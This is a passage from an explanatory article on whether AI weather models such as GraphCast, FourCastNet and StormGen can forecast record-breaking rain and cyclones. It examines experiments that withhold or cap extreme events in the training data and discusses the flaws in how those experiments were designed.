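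A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues took data from 2008 to 2017 and lowered the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area to at most 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving Dubai's own rain unchanged. They then continued training GraphCast on the altered data. The retrained model's forecast for the Dubai storm fell to just above 30 mm. Its rain forecasts also changed greatly in the northern mid-latitudes but little in the tropics, where heavy rain forms differently, so it is unlikely that the extra training simply weakened all heavy rain.

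The experiment shows that the forecast for Dubai depends on storms elsewhere. It doesn't show that GraphCast is unable to extrapolate, because the storms stayed in the training data with their rain capped. Suppose rain rises by 5 mm for every unit of moisture flow, so 6 units bring 30 mm and 12 units bring 60 mm. If rain is capped at 30 mm, 12 units also bring 30 mm in the training data. Any network that learns these data correctly will forecast 30 mm for 12 units, however well it could extrapolate. If the data instead contained no storms above 6 units, a network that had learned the straight line would forecast 60 mm for 12 units, and one that can't extrapolate would forecast less.

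Removing the storms would mean training GraphCast again from random starting values, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

One storm is also weak evidence of how often translocation works. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers, only a handful of which deal explicitly with record-breaking events. One of these examined the July 2021 storm in Henan that broke China's record for hourly rain. GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than ECMWF's HRES forecast did, and when started a few days ahead, it also predicted the rain's development over time better. But it predicted too little total rain, even in forecasts that started when the storm did, and its totals were less accurate than those from HRES.

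Studies of famous storms also don't show how often GraphCast predicts unprecedented rain when none comes.

Public accounts of the Dubai study have overstated the evidence. In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published an article about the study titled *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The longer version of the headline adds an important restriction, "by Learning from Other Regions". Two months earlier, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had listed the inability to forecast unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

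### Five storms above 90 mm

GraphCast under-predicted the heaviest mid-latitude storms, which it should have forecast well if it could learn from strong storms anywhere. Sun and colleagues tested it on the five wettest similar storms from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. These forecasts required no extrapolation beyond the global record, because the training data included a storm with 126 mm.

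Sun and colleagues blame both the scarcity of such storms in the training data and spectral bias. They conclude that extrapolation from weaker storms doesn't explain the success in Dubai, since the models struggle even with rare storms within the range of their training data.

Their evidence for smoothing comes mainly from FuXi. It forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead, although the storm was equally rare in the training data at both lead times. Across all forecasts in April 2024, FuXi lost more fine detail than GraphCast as lead time increased, and by day 10 it had lost some of the broad patterns too.

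This is good evidence that scarcity isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that spectral bias is the other one. Sun and colleagues treat the double penalty as part of spectral bias, although the two have different causes. The same trained network produced FuXi's one-day and five-day forecasts, so it had learned fine detail equally well for both. But by day five, the storm's position and strength were less certain, and the network had taken its own output as input many more times. Blur from uncertainty therefore explains the difference between the forecasts at least as well as spectral bias does.

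Sun and colleagues picked these five storms because they turned out to be the wettest, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. GraphCast's shortfall is roughly the same size as in the earlier bell-curve example, where the best possible least-squares forecast missed about half of each extreme departure from the average. Given how uncertain the rain was five days ahead, even a network that could extrapolate perfectly might have produced the same forecasts. Sun and colleagues say that smoothing could have hidden any ability to extrapolate.

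GraphCast kept most of the Dubai storm's peak at the same lead time, which suggests that this storm was unusually predictable.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

A cleaner test is to remove the strong events from the training data and train the network again from scratch. Sun, Hassanzadeh and others did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example. The researchers chose FourCastNet because it took the least computation to train of the AI weather models. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting values.

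They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, which excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of the five classes. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures in ERA5 were below about 970 hPa.

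| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All samples | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| As many samples removed at random, but all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere | Cyclones stop strengthening near 988 hPa, or weaken from the start |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones in the ocean basin tested | All cyclones strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa, but forecasts are usually less accurate than with all samples |

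For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones at first predicted that Lee would weaken, and the pressures they forecast stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for translocation. The researchers removed strong cyclones in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic from the training data, and the networks could still forecast them there after learning from those in the other basin. This surprised them because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

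Translocation seems to need storms that work in a similar way. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, while mid-latitude storms get theirs mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs.

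The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others at forecasting global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the failure.

The researchers conclude that FourCastNet can't extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones, but the way they removed the samples may have made the failure worse. Suppose a cyclone at 990 hPa is equally likely to be at 984 or 996 hPa six hours later, so that on average its pressure doesn't change. If the researchers delete every case that falls below 988 hPa, only those that rise to 996 hPa remain, and the network learns that cyclones at 990 hPa weaken. This would happen if the removal also covered the states that the network learns to predict, as the description suggests. A network that extrapolated perfectly from such data would forecast that stronger cyclones weaken too, which is what these networks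 forecast.

A natural record has a milder form of this problem, because the strongest cyclone in it must have weakened after its peak.

The experiment also required a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5. Climate change will often require smaller ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that the most extreme rainfall will increase by about 7% for each degree of warming. One degree would raise the wettest similar storm in the Dubai study's training data from 126 mm to about 135 mm. A network that fails to extrapolate across three categories might still forecast 7% more rain than it was trained on, although a single freak storm could exceed the record by much more.

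FourCastNet is also only one model, and the test measured pressure instead of rain. However, Messori and colleagues point to a similar result in a much simpler system. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz-63 equations, a standard three-variable example of chaos. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data included all of the system's typical states, but did very poorly on any region they had left out.

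### Withholding extreme rain

Tsao and colleagues trained StormGen, a diffusion model that produces complete storms for flood planning, on hourly rain over southeast Texas from HRRR, the US physical model. Before training, they removed the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rain rate, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each removed storm from that storm's first hours of rain.

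Many of the generated storms were as extreme as those removed. For a typical removed storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rate, and this share didn't fall consistently as the storms became more severe. For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 versions from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall for the next 24 hours over two watersheds north of central Houston was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the HRRR data.

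StormGen was therefore not limited to the range of its training data, and for Harvey it overshot. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to make storms too long and too wet, and this bias alone would push some storms beyond that range. They also removed storms from the training data based on duration and peak rate combined, so the remaining data could still contain storms as long or as intense as those removed, but not both.

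More importantly, StormGen generates storms instead of forecasting them. Tsao and colleagues set it to produce an extreme storm, while a forecasting network must predict from the weather whether one is coming. Parts of the paper are also illustrations instead of measurements. For example, the caption of its comparison with NowcastNet describes the rain maps and forecasts as constructed examples. An independent repeat of the withholding experiment would therefore be useful.

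In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) test this question more directly for rain. They train one graph neural network on a 4 km climate simulation of Western Europe and a second with the heaviest rain masked. They compare how much rain each network produces in rare events, such as those expected once in many years, with the amounts in the original simulation. Their abstract for a September 2026 conference describes the design but gives no results.

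The second network may forecast too little rain even if it can extrapolate. In the eight-cell example, masking every value above 20 mm/h removes the storm and leaves only dry outcomes for the same input. The best forecast then falls from 5 mm/h to zero, because the masking has changed the average the network learns.

Researchers can avoid this by withholding cases based on the weather that precedes the rain. They could remove every case with moisture flow above a set limit from the training data, whether or not heavy rain followed, and then test the network on those cases. The relationship between weather and rain in the remaining data would stay correct, and the network would have to extend it to stronger flows. To rule out translocation, they would have to remove such cases everywhere, not just in the region they test.
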